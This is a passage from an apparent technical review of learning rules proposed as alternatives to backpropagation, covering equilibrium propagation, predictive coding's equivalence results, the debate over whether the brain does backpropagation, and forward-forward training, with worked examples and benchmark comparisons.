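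They also tried separate forward and backward connections. The existing rule for such networks left an error of 75.5 percent, and the two sets of weights did not align. Giving both sets the same changes and the same decay, as in the Kolen–Pollack method, reduced the error to 13.2 percent. Equilibrium propagation can therefore work without exact weight copies, with a moderate loss of accuracy, provided that both sets receive matched updates. This same condition made the Kolen–Pollack method biologically doubtful.

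Deep networks remained hard to train, for much the same reason as in predictive coding. The effect of the nudge fades on its way back from the output, so the two settled states are almost identical in early layers and their difference carries little information. In *Scalable Equilibrium Propagation via Intermediate Error Signals for Deep Convolutional CRNNs*, Lin, Bal and Sengupta (2025) added nudges at intermediate layers, taken either from the labels or from a second network that had already learned the task. This let them train deeper versions of a plain convolutional network than earlier work had.

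*Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, 2025) instead used skip connections, which carry activity past some of the layers. Its network with 13 sets of weights had an error of 6.1 percent on CIFAR-10, matching a similar feedforward network trained with backpropagation, but on CIFAR-100 its error was 4 points higher. Without the skip connections, the network's loss hardly fell during training.

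Laborieux and Zenke had meanwhile trained the first networks on ImageNet with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and matched an equivalent network trained with backpropagation. In June 2026, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reported results on full-size images. Its network had a top-5 error of 13.23 percent, against 12.20 percent for backpropagation, and a top-1 accuracy of 66.2 percent, against 67.7 percent.

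This was a predictive coding network with eight convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, ReLU units and no batch normalisation. Its energy function saves a great deal of computation because the free phase is a single forward pass and only the nudged phases need relaxation. Kerjan and colleagues used centred nudges of 0.05 and ten relaxation steps, updating the even-numbered layers and then the odd-numbered ones in each step. A variant with skip connections did about equally well, at 13.32 percent against 12.1 percent for backpropagation.

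The table gives top-1 error for the main comparisons.

| Network and data | Equilibrium propagation | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 11.1% | Laborieux and colleagues |
| 13 sets of weights, CIFAR-10 | 6.1% | 6.2% | E P and Srinivasan |
| 13 sets of weights, CIFAR-100 | 29.0% | 24.9% | E P and Srinivasan |
| 5 layers, ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 60.0% | 59.8% | Kerjan and colleagues |
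| 10 layers, full-size ImageNet | 33.8% | 32.4% | Kerjan and colleagues |

To find out which choices mattered, Kerjan and colleagues varied them in the five-layer network. On CIFAR-100, nudging and clamping performed about equally well. On the small ImageNet pictures, nudging with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, was clearly better than clamping, unless all the nudges were positive. Nudging with a squared-error loss was also clearly worse than nudging with cross-entropy. Backpropagation also did worse with squared error, with an error of 70.7 percent compared with 59.8 percent under cross-entropy. Much of nudging's advantage over clamping on this task seems to come from being able to use a better loss.

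The direction of the nudge mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Negative nudges and nudges of random sign performed nearly as well as centred nudging, and random signs gave a top-5 error of 14.02 percent on full-size ImageNet. Because they need only one nudged phase, training took 10 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 18 days for centred nudging and 36 hours for backpropagation.

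Kerjan and colleagues state that it is unclear whether hardware could run this network efficiently, although analogue hardware is the main reason for interest in the method. In their simulation, the total energy often rises during the nudged phase, so the network may settle at a saddle point, where the energy falls in some directions, rather than at a minimum. The gradient formula still applies there, but a physical circuit that only lowers its energy would be unlikely to stop at such a point. The result is therefore better evidence about the learning rule than about any device. It suggests that when simulated physical networks fail to scale, the networks may be a bigger cause than equilibrium propagation.

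### Generating images

All these networks classify images. *POTENTIALEP* (Gower, October 2026) uses equilibrium propagation to train a network that generates them. It builds on Energy Matching, a method in which a network assigns any picture a single number, called the potential. Training shapes the potential so that realistic pictures lie at its low points. To generate a picture, the program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the potential. Calculating the direction of the adjustment normally takes a backward pass at every step.

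Gower replaces the backward pass with the relaxation of a predictive coding network with a small constant force on its output. In the worked network, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the slope is 1. A force of 0.001 on the output makes the errors settle at a size of 0.001 at the output and 0.002 at the hidden unit. The energy's slope with respect to the input is then 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, and dividing by the force gives the slope of 1. Networks trained in the ordinary way can generate pictures with this method with almost no loss of quality.

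The training loss depends on a slope, but a nudge can only move activities, so Gower uses a simulated spring to tie the pixels to a mixture of a training picture and random noise. The slope stretches the spring, so the pixels settle at a distance from the mixture that encodes the slope. A nudge can then push the pixels toward the distance that the correct slope would give. The resulting weight changes had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with those of backpropagation.

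The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The network scored 3.64 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.54 for backpropagation. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Gower treats differences below about 0.2 as too small to measure reliably. Earlier generative models trained by equilibrium propagation had not gone beyond MNIST.

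The training still used some backward passes. Its final stage compares real pictures with generated ones, and to save time Gower produced the generated ones with an ordinary copy of the network that computed its slopes by backpropagation. He also found the settled states with a fast solver related to error-based predictive coding, and one sweep of that solver is algebraically the same as a backward pass. The experiment therefore shows that the settled states contain the right weight changes, but not that a network using only local signals would reach those states in a useful time. Even with the fast solver, each training step required about sixteen times as much computation as a step of backpropagation.

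## When these rules compute the same gradient as backpropagation

In Gower's image generator, equilibrium propagation produced almost the same weight changes as backpropagation. Since 2017, researchers have proved several theorems about when such agreement holds, but discussions of them often confuse three claims. The first is that a rule computes the gradient exactly, so a network trained with it has the same weights throughout training as one trained with backpropagation. The second is that the rule only approaches the gradient in some limit, such as an ever smaller nudge, so small differences can add up over many updates. The third is that the rule takes different steps but still reaches the same minima of the loss. Only the first guarantees that findings about a network trained with backpropagation also hold for one trained with the other rule.

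### Small errors and a weak pull from the target

Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, compared how predictive coding and backpropagation calculate hidden errors. Once a predictive coding network has settled, each hidden unit's error is the weighted sum of the errors of the units it feeds, multiplied by the slope of its activation function. Backpropagation uses the same formula, but with the activities from the forward pass instead of the settled ones. In the worked network, the hidden activity is 0.5 in the forward pass and 0.9 after settling, and the output error falls from 1 to 0.2.

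The two rules therefore agree when relaxation barely moves the activities. This happens when the output already matches the target, since neither rule then changes the weights. It also happens, approximately, when the output is close to the target. With a target of 1.01 in the worked network, predictive coding changes the weights by about +0.004 and +0.001, and backpropagation by +0.02 and +0.005. Predictive coding's changes are in almost the right ratio, but both are a fifth of the correct size. As with the weak clamp in coupled learning, the direction can also be wrong when there are several outputs.

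Whittington and Bogacz also found a condition under which the weight changes approach backpropagation's for errors of any size. The energy can divide each layer's squared error by a variance for that layer. A large variance at the output reduces the target's effect on the hidden activities. It also shrinks every weight change, but a higher learning rate compensates. In the worked network, an output variance of V gives a rescaled change to w1 of 2V / (V + 4). This is +0.4 when V is 1. When V is 100, it is about +1.92, and the change to w2 is +0.499. The changes reach backpropagation's values of +2 and +0.5 exactly only in the limit of infinite variance.

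On MNIST, networks with two hidden layers of 600 units reached a validation error of 1.7 to 1.8 percent whether they were trained with backpropagation or with predictive coding at output variances of 1 and 100. Good accuracy on this task therefore did not depend on closely matching the gradient. Whittington and Bogacz call the convergence to backpropagation "more of a theoretical result", because the error neurons become almost silent as the variance grows. Real neurons that communicate in spikes might not transmit such small signals reliably.

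### Holding the predictions fixed

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) went further, arguing in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* that the settled errors equal the backpropagated ones in any network that can be written as a computation graph. Such a graph breaks a calculation into elementary operations, with arrows from each operation to those that use its result, and has no loops. Nearly all neural networks fit this description, including recurrent ones once each time step is treated as a separate layer.

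Predictive coding needs an additional assumption for its errors to match those of backpropagation exactly. Ordinarily, its predictions change as the activities change. Under the fixed prediction assumption, the network keeps using the values from the forward pass, both during relaxation and in the weight updates. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) shows that the settled errors are then exactly those of backpropagation.

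In the worked network, the forward pass predicts 0.5 for the hidden unit and 1 for the output. The output error therefore stays at 2 − 1 = 1 throughout relaxation. The hidden activity h changes at each step by

change in h = γ (−(h − 0.5) + 2 × 1)

and stops when h − 0.5 = 2. The hidden error is then 2, so w1 changes by 2 × 1 = +2. The change to w2 is the output error times the stored hidden activity, 1 × 0.5 = +0.5. Holding the predictions fixed has turned +0.4 and +0.18 into the backpropagation changes.

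It has also changed the role of the hidden activity, which now only stores an error. In ordinary predictive coding, the settled value of 0.9 would bring the output closer to the target. Here the settled value is 2.5, which would give an output of 5, further from the target than before.

Millidge and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of digits. They also trained a recurrent network to classify names and another to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Accuracy was about the same as with backpropagation. But relaxation took 100 to 200 iterations, each needing about as much computation as a backward pass, so the convolutional network needed roughly a hundred times as much computation as with backpropagation.

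### Updating each layer at a set step

Song, Lukasiewicz and colleagues obtained the exact gradient in a different way in *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?* (2020). Their method starts with a forward pass, which makes all hidden errors zero, and uses a relaxation step size of exactly 1. It updates each layer's weights at one set step, beginning with the layer nearest the output. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) notes that this version does not need fixed predictions.

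In the worked network, the output error is 1 and the hidden activity is 0.5 at step 0, so w2 changes by +0.5. The hidden activity then moves by 2 × 1, from 0.5 to 2.5. At step 1 the hidden error is 2, so w1 changes by +2. The timing is essential because updating w2 at step 1 instead would give an output error of 2 − 2 × 2.5 = −3 and change w2 by −3 × 2.5 = −7.5.

In *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Salvatori, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2021) extended the proof to convolutional networks and to recurrent networks that produce one output per sequence. They also noted that the earlier approximation results compare the rules over a single weight update, and that nobody had shown the differences stay small over many updates.

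*Reverse Differentiation via Predictive Coding* (2022), by Salvatori, Song and colleagues, showed that the method failed on networks with skip connections. After a single update, the weights of a ResNet-18 and a transformer differed greatly from those produced by backpropagation. In a network with skip connections, the error can reach a weight by routes of different lengths and so arrive at two different steps, but each weight updates only once. In the paper's simplest example, the signal leaving weight z₃ reaches the output both directly and through two more weights, z₂ and z₁. The correct change to z₃ is proportional to 1 + z₁z₂, but the method gives only z₁z₂. If z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 2, the change is half the correct size.

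Salvatori and colleagues solved this by adding units to the shorter route that copy their input, so that both parts of the error arrive together. They proved that the method then matches backpropagation on any computation graph. One update of a transformer took 20.5 milliseconds with this method, 20.4 with backpropagation and 1,843 with standard predictive coding.

The table shows what each version does in the worked network.

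| Version | Change to w1 | Change to w2 | Relation to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive coding | +0.4 | +0.18 | Different |
| Output variance of 100, rescaled | +1.92 | +0.499 | Approaches it as the variance grows |
| Fixed predictions, fully settled | +2 | +0.5 | Equal |
| Weights updated at set steps | +2 | +0.5 | Equal |

### The general result for energy-based networks

Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, traced these results, and those for equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning, to one property. They write the total energy as

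E = I + λL

where I is the network's internal energy, L is the loss and λ sets how strongly the loss affects the activities. In the free phase λ is zero, and the network settles where the internal energy is flat, so ∂I/∂x = 0 for every activity x. When the loss is switched on, the activities begin to move downhill on E:

initial movement of x = −∂I/∂x − λ ∂L/∂x = −λ ∂L/∂x

The internal energy exerts no force at that point, so the movement follows the gradient of the loss alone. In the worked network with its output clamped, I is ½(h − 0.5)² and L is ½(2 − 2h)². At h = 0.5, the only force comes from the loss, which pushes h upward with a force of 2λ, or λ times the size of backpropagation's hidden error. As h rises, the internal energy pulls it back. With λ = 1, the two forces balance at h = 0.9, where the network settles.

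In a deeper network the push travels back one layer at a time, so the result applies to the first movement of each layer. Song's method uses these first movements, which is why each layer has to update at a particular step. The other methods let the whole network settle a second time and then update all the weights together. By then the activities have moved away from the free state, so the updates only approximate the backpropagation gradient. They match it exactly in the limit as λ shrinks to zero. The proof already given for equilibrium propagation applies here too, because it does not depend on a particular energy function.

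In the worked network, the hidden error settles at 2λ / (1 + 4λ). Dividing by λ gives 2 / (1 + 4λ), which approaches 2 as λ approaches 0. Setting λ to 1/V, where V is the output variance, gives Whittington and Bogacz's formula, so a large V has the same effect as a weak loss.

Equilibrium propagation keeps the second state close to the first by weakening the loss. Xie and Seung's 2003 version of contrastive Hebbian learning instead clamps the output and makes the feedback weaker with each layer. Millidge and colleagues tested a weak loss in a four-layer predictive coding network on MNIST. With the loss scaled by λ = 0.01, the cosine similarity between the network's weight changes and the gradient never fell below 0.999.

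The method matches backpropagation in an ordinary feedforward network only if the free state equals that network's forward pass. This is true of predictive coding but not of a Hopfield network, where the method gives the gradient of the loss at the network's own settled output. The theorem does not cover feedback alignment, target propagation or prospective configuration. Al Mubasher and Awad count predictive coding as an approximate or implicit gradient method only when the assumptions behind the equivalence hold.

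### The argument that the brain does backpropagation

In 2021 a post on the discussion site LessWrong, titled "Predictive Coding Has Been Unified With Backpropagation", brought the computation-graph paper to a much wider audience. *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes its claim that the paper "permanently fuses artificial intelligence and neuroscience into a single mathematical field". Some readers drew a conclusion about the brain, which rests on three premises:

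1. The brain learns by predictive coding.
2. Predictive coding makes the same weight changes as backpropagation.
3. Two systems that make the same weight changes learn about equally well.

If all three are true, the brain has no better learning rule than artificial networks do. People's ability to learn from fewer examples would then have to come from something else, such as the brain's size, its built-in structure or years of earlier experience. The Astral Codex Ten post concludes only that this research is some evidence that artificial and natural intelligence are more alike than people had thought.

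The first premise is unproven. Some cortical neurons respond less to repeated stimuli and more to unlikely ones, as prediction-error neurons might. But Rosenbaum found that the errors in predictive coding do not always correspond to surprise. He gave an image network a picture of a triceratops with the correct label, and the errors were largest on the animal itself, because those pixels affect the loss most. So a neuron that responds to surprise may not carry the error that this kind of learning requires. Basic predictive coding also requires matching connections in both directions and a separate error neuron for every activity neuron.

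The second premise is true only of the modified versions. Ordinary predictive coding, the theory that the neuroscience evidence supports, changes the weights differently from backpropagation. The argument works only if the brain uses fixed predictions, precisely timed updates or very weak feedback, and evidence for predictive coding in general is not evidence for any of these.

The third premise holds only when the network, the data and the loss are the same, and brains and artificial networks differ in all three. A brain could also compute gradients as one part of a more powerful learning method. Even a proof that synapses follow the gradient would not show that people and artificial networks need the same amount of data.

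Some readers took the hundredfold increase in computation as a reason to doubt that evolution would have produced such a method. Others replied that the extra computation comes from simulating relaxation on a digital computer, whereas the layers of a brain could all settle at once. That reply is reasonable, but a brain would still have to settle before its input changed, and relaxation becomes much slower as networks get deeper.

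### Backpropagation with extra steps

Rosenbaum accepts the mathematics but questions what it shows about biology. With fixed predictions and a step size of 1, each hidden error stays at zero until the signal arrives, then jumps to its final value and never changes again. Removing the steps that do nothing leaves the ordinary backward pass. He concludes that the method is "just backpropagation with extra steps". Any circuit that could run it could also run backpropagation, so he questions whether it is any more plausible. (Anyone implementing his algorithms should use the signs in Rosenbaum's *Correction* (2025), because the original pseudocode has some of them reversed.)

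Fixed predictions also do not follow from the probability theory behind predictive coding; researchers added them to obtain the gradient. A brain would have to store the values from the forward pass while the activities changed, which is one of the requirements that made backpropagation implausible. The assumption also removes a possible advantage. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley had suggested that adjustable variances could help a network allow for noise, but Rosenbaum proved that with fixed predictions, the variances of the hidden layers do not affect the weight changes.

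His experiments show that the strict version, without fixed predictions, can learn without following the gradient. On MNIST it was about as accurate as backpropagation, although its updates to the first two layers differed substantially from the gradient. But on a larger network for CIFAR-10, its loss grew. The version with fixed predictions trained that network, but took 848 seconds, compared with 58 for backpropagation. A step size of 1 reduced this to 300 seconds.

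Song's method avoids fixed predictions, but each layer must update at the right time. Millidge and colleagues observe that methods of this kind typically require "a complex set of control signals". Song and colleagues also proposed a version that switches between prediction and learning by itself, according to NeurIPS's published reviews of *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?* (2020). The equivalence with backpropagation still holds only under specific conditions. In networks with skip connections, the extra copying units make the timing requirements even stricter.

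By 2023 Beren Millidge, who had helped to prove several of these results, had come to see approximating backpropagation as largely a dead end. He argued that the assumptions that bring a rule close to backpropagation also make it biologically implausible in most of the same ways, and that the rule's relationship to backpropagation amounts to a few lines of simple mathematics. His criticism included equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning. It carries more weight because he was criticising his own work, but it concerns these rules as theories of the brain. He still thought energy-based methods could be useful on analogue hardware.

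### Reaching the same minima by a different path

Some researchers still defend the hypothesis that the brain approximates backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) acknowledges that this hypothesis "remains controversial" and describes a model with separate error neurons and connections based on the macaque visual cortex. The model closely approximates backpropagation without needing one error neuron for every activity neuron. Its designers started from backpropagation and looked for a circuit that could carry it out, so the model shows that such a circuit is possible but does not show that the cortex contains one.

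A better reply to Rosenbaum and Millidge is that a learning rule doesn't need to match the gradient. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) proves that ordinary predictive coding, without fixed predictions or weak feedback, converges to critical points (where the gradient is zero) of the loss that backpropagation minimises. The proof treats training as a form of expectation maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and adjusting a model to fit the estimates. Relaxation estimates the hidden quantities, and the weight updates adjust the model.

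In the worked network, the two rules can take different steps but have the same possible solutions. The settled energy is the ordinary loss divided by 1 + w2², so the energy is zero exactly when the loss is zero, which happens whenever w1 × w2 = 2. Both rules can stop at any of these pairs of weights, although they usually stop at different ones.

Millidge and colleagues also showed that ordinary predictive coding lies between backpropagation and target propagation. For the worked network, their formula for the settled hidden activity is

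h = (w1 × input + w2 × target) / (1 + w2²) = (0.5 + 4) / 5 = 0.9

The activity of 0.9 is four fifths of the way from its forward-pass value, 0.5, to the target that target propagation would set, 1. A large output variance keeps the activity near 0.5, where the rule behaves like backpropagation, and a small variance moves it toward 1.

The theorem shows that predictive coding need not imitate backpropagation to learn, but it does not guarantee equal performance, because a critical point can be a saddle point or a poor minimum. The analysis also assumes that relaxation finds the settled state, which is hard to reach in deep networks. In Qi's ten-layer network, standard predictive coding performed far worse than backpropagation.

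Equally good solutions can also use different weights. Suppose the worked network's input of 1 has a target of 1 half the time and 3 the other half. The best output is 2, and if each update averages over both targets, backpropagation stops at any pair of weights whose product is 2. Predictive coding keeps raising w2 and lowering w1, because a larger w2 reduces the settled energy even when the output stays the same. The two networks end up with the same output, but their weights and hidden activities grow further apart.

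## The forward-forward algorithm: giving each layer its own objective

The forward-forward algorithm gives each layer its own objective, so the early layers learn without receiving the output error. They still receive it in predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, although those methods can give a network different weights from backpropagation's. Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in December 2022, partly for hardware that cannot run backpropagation. The network runs forward twice, once on real data and once on false data, with no backward pass. Each layer learns to produce high goodness, usually defined as the sum of its squared activities, for the real data and low goodness for the false data.

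### Training one layer

A layer converts its goodness G into a probability that the input is real:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − G))

Here θ is a threshold. *Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm* (Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) follows Hinton's code and sets θ to the number of units in the layer, so θ is 2 for a layer of two units. Suppose a real example produces the activities (1, 2) and a false one produces (0.5, 1). Their goodness values are 1² + 2² = 5 and 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, so the layer assigns them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.32 of being real.

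Training raises the first probability and lowers the second. Because goodness is a sum of squares, its derivative with respect to a weight is 2xy, where x is the activity at the sending end and y the activity at the receiving end. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the weight changes by

+2 (1 − p) x y  for real data

−2 p x y  for false data

This is Hebb's rule for real data and its reverse for false data, and the changes shrink as the layer's answers improve. If an input to the first unit has an activity of 1 in both passes, the real example adds 2 × 0.047 × 1 × 1 = 0.09 to its weight, and the false example subtracts 2 × 0.32 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.32. The weight falls, since an input active in both passes does not help separate them. An input active only for real examples gains weight.

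Before the activities go to the next layer, the program normalises their length. Scodellaro and colleagues divide each activity by the root mean square of the layer's activities, which is 1.58 for the real example and 0.79 for the false one. Both examples then become (0.63, 1.26), and the next layer cannot tell them apart. Without this step, the next layer could copy its input and obtain goodness of 5 and 1.25 without learning anything. Normalisation removes the length, which the first layer has already used for its score, and keeps the direction, meaning the relative sizes of the activities. In practice real and false examples also differ in direction, and the later layers have to learn from that difference. (The two-weight network cannot illustrate this, because a layer with one unit has no relative sizes to pass on.)

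Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, worked out that the sum of squares is the best possible score if the summed inputs to the units follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and real data differ from false data only in having a wider spread. In the networks they measured, these conditions did not hold, because the spreads for real and false data were nearly equal and most of the variation lay in a few directions.

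They also found that a layer can lower its loss without learning. Some versions of the algorithm base the loss only on the difference in goodness between a real and a false example. If the real example scores 5 and the false one 1.25, doubling every weight raises the scores to 20 and 5. The difference grows from 3.75 to 15, but the layer separates the examples no better. Giannitrapani and Frezza rescale the activities by how much they vary on false data, so that the overall size of the weights has no effect. This closed 16 to 61 percent of the gap to backpropagation, depending on the data and the network. Hinton's fixed threshold also kept the scale from growing without limit but did not improve accuracy, so stopping the growth is not enough by itself to improve it.

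### Labels and false data

In the two-weight network, no strictly local rule could follow the output loss unless the target arrived with the input. The forward-forward algorithm includes the target in the input. For MNIST, Hinton wrote the label into the first ten pixels of each image, with one bright pixel to mark the digit. A real example is an image with its correct label, and a false example is an image with a wrong one. Both sets contain every kind of image and every label, so a layer can separate them only by learning which labels fit which images.

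To classify a new image, the program runs the network once with each of the ten labels written onto the image, adds up the layers' goodness for each run and chooses the label with the highest total, as *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes. A task with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 runs per image. A linear classifier trained on the hidden activities can be used instead, and it needs only one run per image.

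False data can also be made without labels, by using a mask to combine parts of two real images. *The Integrated Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) favors wrong labels because they are easier to produce and to transfer to other image datasets.

A label in the corner of the image does not work in a convolutional network, because each filter covers only a few pixels and most of its positions miss the label. Scodellaro and colleagues spread the label over the whole image, either as a wave pattern that differs for each class or as a set of changes to the shapes in the picture. The changes to the shapes work better on complex images, because the network can learn to recognise a simple pattern instead of the picture.

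### From 59 to 92 percent on CIFAR-10

Hinton's non-convolutional networks reached about 59 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The plain method did worse in a standard convolutional network. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (Yousefiramandi, 2026) reports 29.9 percent accuracy, compared with 90.1 percent when the same network was trained with backpropagation.

Much of the later progress came from dropping the contrast between real and false data. In 2024 Andreas Papachristodoulou and colleagues divided each layer's channels (the outputs of its filters) into one group per class, and trained the correct class's group to have the highest goodness. Their network reached 78.1 percent accuracy. DeeperForward (2025) changed the normalisation and the goodness measure so that 17-layer networks could learn, and reached 88.7 percent. Both methods need more channels as the number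 of classes grows, which makes them impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 89.4 percent for another 17-layer network.

Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, removed the link between channels and classes. They divide each channel's output into patches and compute the mean squared activity in each patch. A fixed random matrix turns these numbers into one score per class, and the layer learns by minimizing the standard classification loss on the scores. This method reached 90.6 percent accuracy. *HCL-FF* (May 2026) reported 91.7 percent after 1,000 passes through the data. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, reached 91.8 percent by learning a scaling factor for each layer's goodness and adding up all the layers' predictions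 to get the final answer.

These newer methods still update each layer from its own loss, but they differ from Hinton's proposal in that every layer receives the correct label directly and learns to classify. Researchers were already training layers with their own classifiers before 2022.

Architecture and training settings also account for much of the rise. In a network that Yousefiramandi designed for forward-forward training, the method reached 89.0 percent accuracy, though it still used backpropagation inside each block. Backpropagation through the whole network reached 93.9 percent with augmentation (random changes to the training images) and 87.4 percent without it. Augmentation made a bigger difference to accuracy than the choice of learning rule did, so comparisons between papers with different settings are unreliable.

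### Larger images and more classes

Forward-forward training usually falls further behind backpropagation on harder tasks. In 2025, Gong and colleagues were the first to report forward-forward training on full ImageNet, with 26.2 percent top-1 accuracy. In January 2026 they raised this to 51.6 percent, using a ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels, but gave no backpropagation result for that network. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reports 66.0 percent, but its network used frozen convolutional layers from a VGG already trained on ImageNet, so the result does not show that the method can train such layers.

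In a June 2026 paper, Chen audited how far the method scales by training the same network with the same settings under forward-forward and backpropagation. The backpropagation version also had a classifier at every layer. Forward-forward training was 2.4 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points behind on CIFAR-100. In a separate set of short runs on CIFAR-100, the gap fell from 11.4 to 8.0 points when Chen labeled the same images with 20 broad categories instead of 100 narrow ones. The gap with 100 classes roughly halves with longer training, so the short runs are better evidence of the direction of this effect than of its size.

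The pattern reversed on artificial data labeled by a random "teacher" network, where forward-forward training went from 0.2 points behind backpropagation with five classes to 2.0 points ahead with 50. Adding classes of photographs usually requires finer distinctions, while adding classes to the artificial task mainly increases the number of outputs. Chen concludes that artificial tests overstate how well the method will work on real images.

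On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and full-size images, Chen's network reached 49.4 percent. The audit calls this a ceiling, but *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026) had already reported 73.0 percent in May 2026, still 14.6 points below backpropagation. Ordinary goodness squares each channel separately, so it doesn't measure which features occur together. Jiang and colleagues also square weighted sums of channels. For two activities a and b, (a + b)² contains the product 2ab, which is large only when both are active.

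The table compares the two rules in cases where the same researchers trained similar networks with both.

| Data | Classes | Forward-forward | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.3% | 93.7% | Chen |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 67.3% | 73.2% | Chen |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.8% | 70.2% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 50.3% | 54.2% | Jiang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 73.0% | 87.6% | Jiang and colleagues |
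| ImageNet | 1,000 | 23.0% | 46.2% | Gong and colleagues |

The one case where forward-forward training is ahead depends on a backpropagation score 3 points below the one Chen obtained with a similar network.

### The memory saving

A forward-forward layer can update its weights immediately and discard its activities instead of storing them for a backward pass, so the memory needed for activities should not grow with depth. Jiang and colleagues measured 39 to 53 percent less peak memory than with backpropagation, but part of the saving came from using a network with far fewer parameters.

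Chen compared the method with the form of backpropagation that engineers use when memory is limited. The test used full-size images, 128 per weight update, on a graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Peak memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | 8.18 GB | 14 |
| Backpropagation, batch split in two | 4.18 GB | 157 |
| Backpropagation, activities recomputed | 6.35 GB | 92 |
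| Forward-forward | 7.90 GB | 138 |

Ordinary backpropagation overflowed into the computer's slower main memory. Backpropagation with gradient accumulation, which processes 64 images at a time and adds up the gradients before changing the weights, needed about half as much memory as forward-forward training and ran faster. The claimed saving therefore disappears against this baseline. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the forward-forward network processed all 128 images at once and would presumably also need less memory with a split batch. Still, backpropagation can train a network of this size on a small processor. Chen leaves open whether the advantage might return in much deeper networks or with layers spread over several processors.

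### The Price of Locality

In September 2026 Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, offered a theory of why the method falls short. Part of it concerns the fact that all the layers learn at once. If every layer but one stayed frozen, that layer's loss would fall steadily toward its minimum, at least near the starting weights. But each update to a layer changes the input of the next, which then has to adapt to a moving target. Wu and colleagues prove that after k steps, the average distance V of the layers' losses from their minima satisfies

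Vₖ ≤ (1 − ημ/2)ᵏ V₀ + C

Here η is the learning rate and μ describes how steep the losses are. The first term shrinks toward zero with training, but C does not. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it computes all its updates from one shared loss. The formula is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that learning stops at C. But in a small experiment with 2 to 16 layers, the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps and then levelled off at a value that depended on the number of layers.

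The theory also predicts that deep layers will respond to all inputs in nearly the same way. If a layer's activities are almost identical for images of a cat and a truck, its goodness pushes the weights in almost the same direction for both. Under backpropagation, the two images have different output errors, and the backward pass carries that difference to every layer. Wu and colleagues prove that the activities for different inputs converge exponentially with depth, but they assume independent random weights and activities that are already close to identical. The proof therefore describes how a collapse would proceed, but does not show that training causes one.

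Measurements by Wu and colleagues support part of this account. In a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, each layer's error signals varied in effectively 2.2 independent directions under forward-forward training and 31.7 under backpropagation. In a three-layer network, they altered each weight update so that all its directions had equal strength. This raised forward-forward accuracy from 47.4 to 57.7 percent, but backpropagation with the same change reached 79.0 percent, so most of the gap remained.

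The image results give less support to the claim that the gap grows with depth. On CIFAR-10, the plain method trailed backpropagation by 31 points with three layers, 33 with six and 32 with nine. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the plain method reached 73.7 percent accuracy with three layers in another of the paper's experiments, which used different settings, compared with 48 percent here. The best method that gives each block its own classifier trailed backpropagation on CIFAR-100 by 13.1 points in an 18-layer residual network and by 11.1 points in a 108-layer one.

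The method does much worse on language. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. For comparison, they also tested local cross-entropy, in which each layer has its own output and learns to predict the next token. The table gives the perplexities.

| Parameters | Layers | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-forward |
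|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 2 | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 4 | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 6 | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 8 | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 12 | 28 | 42 | 258 |

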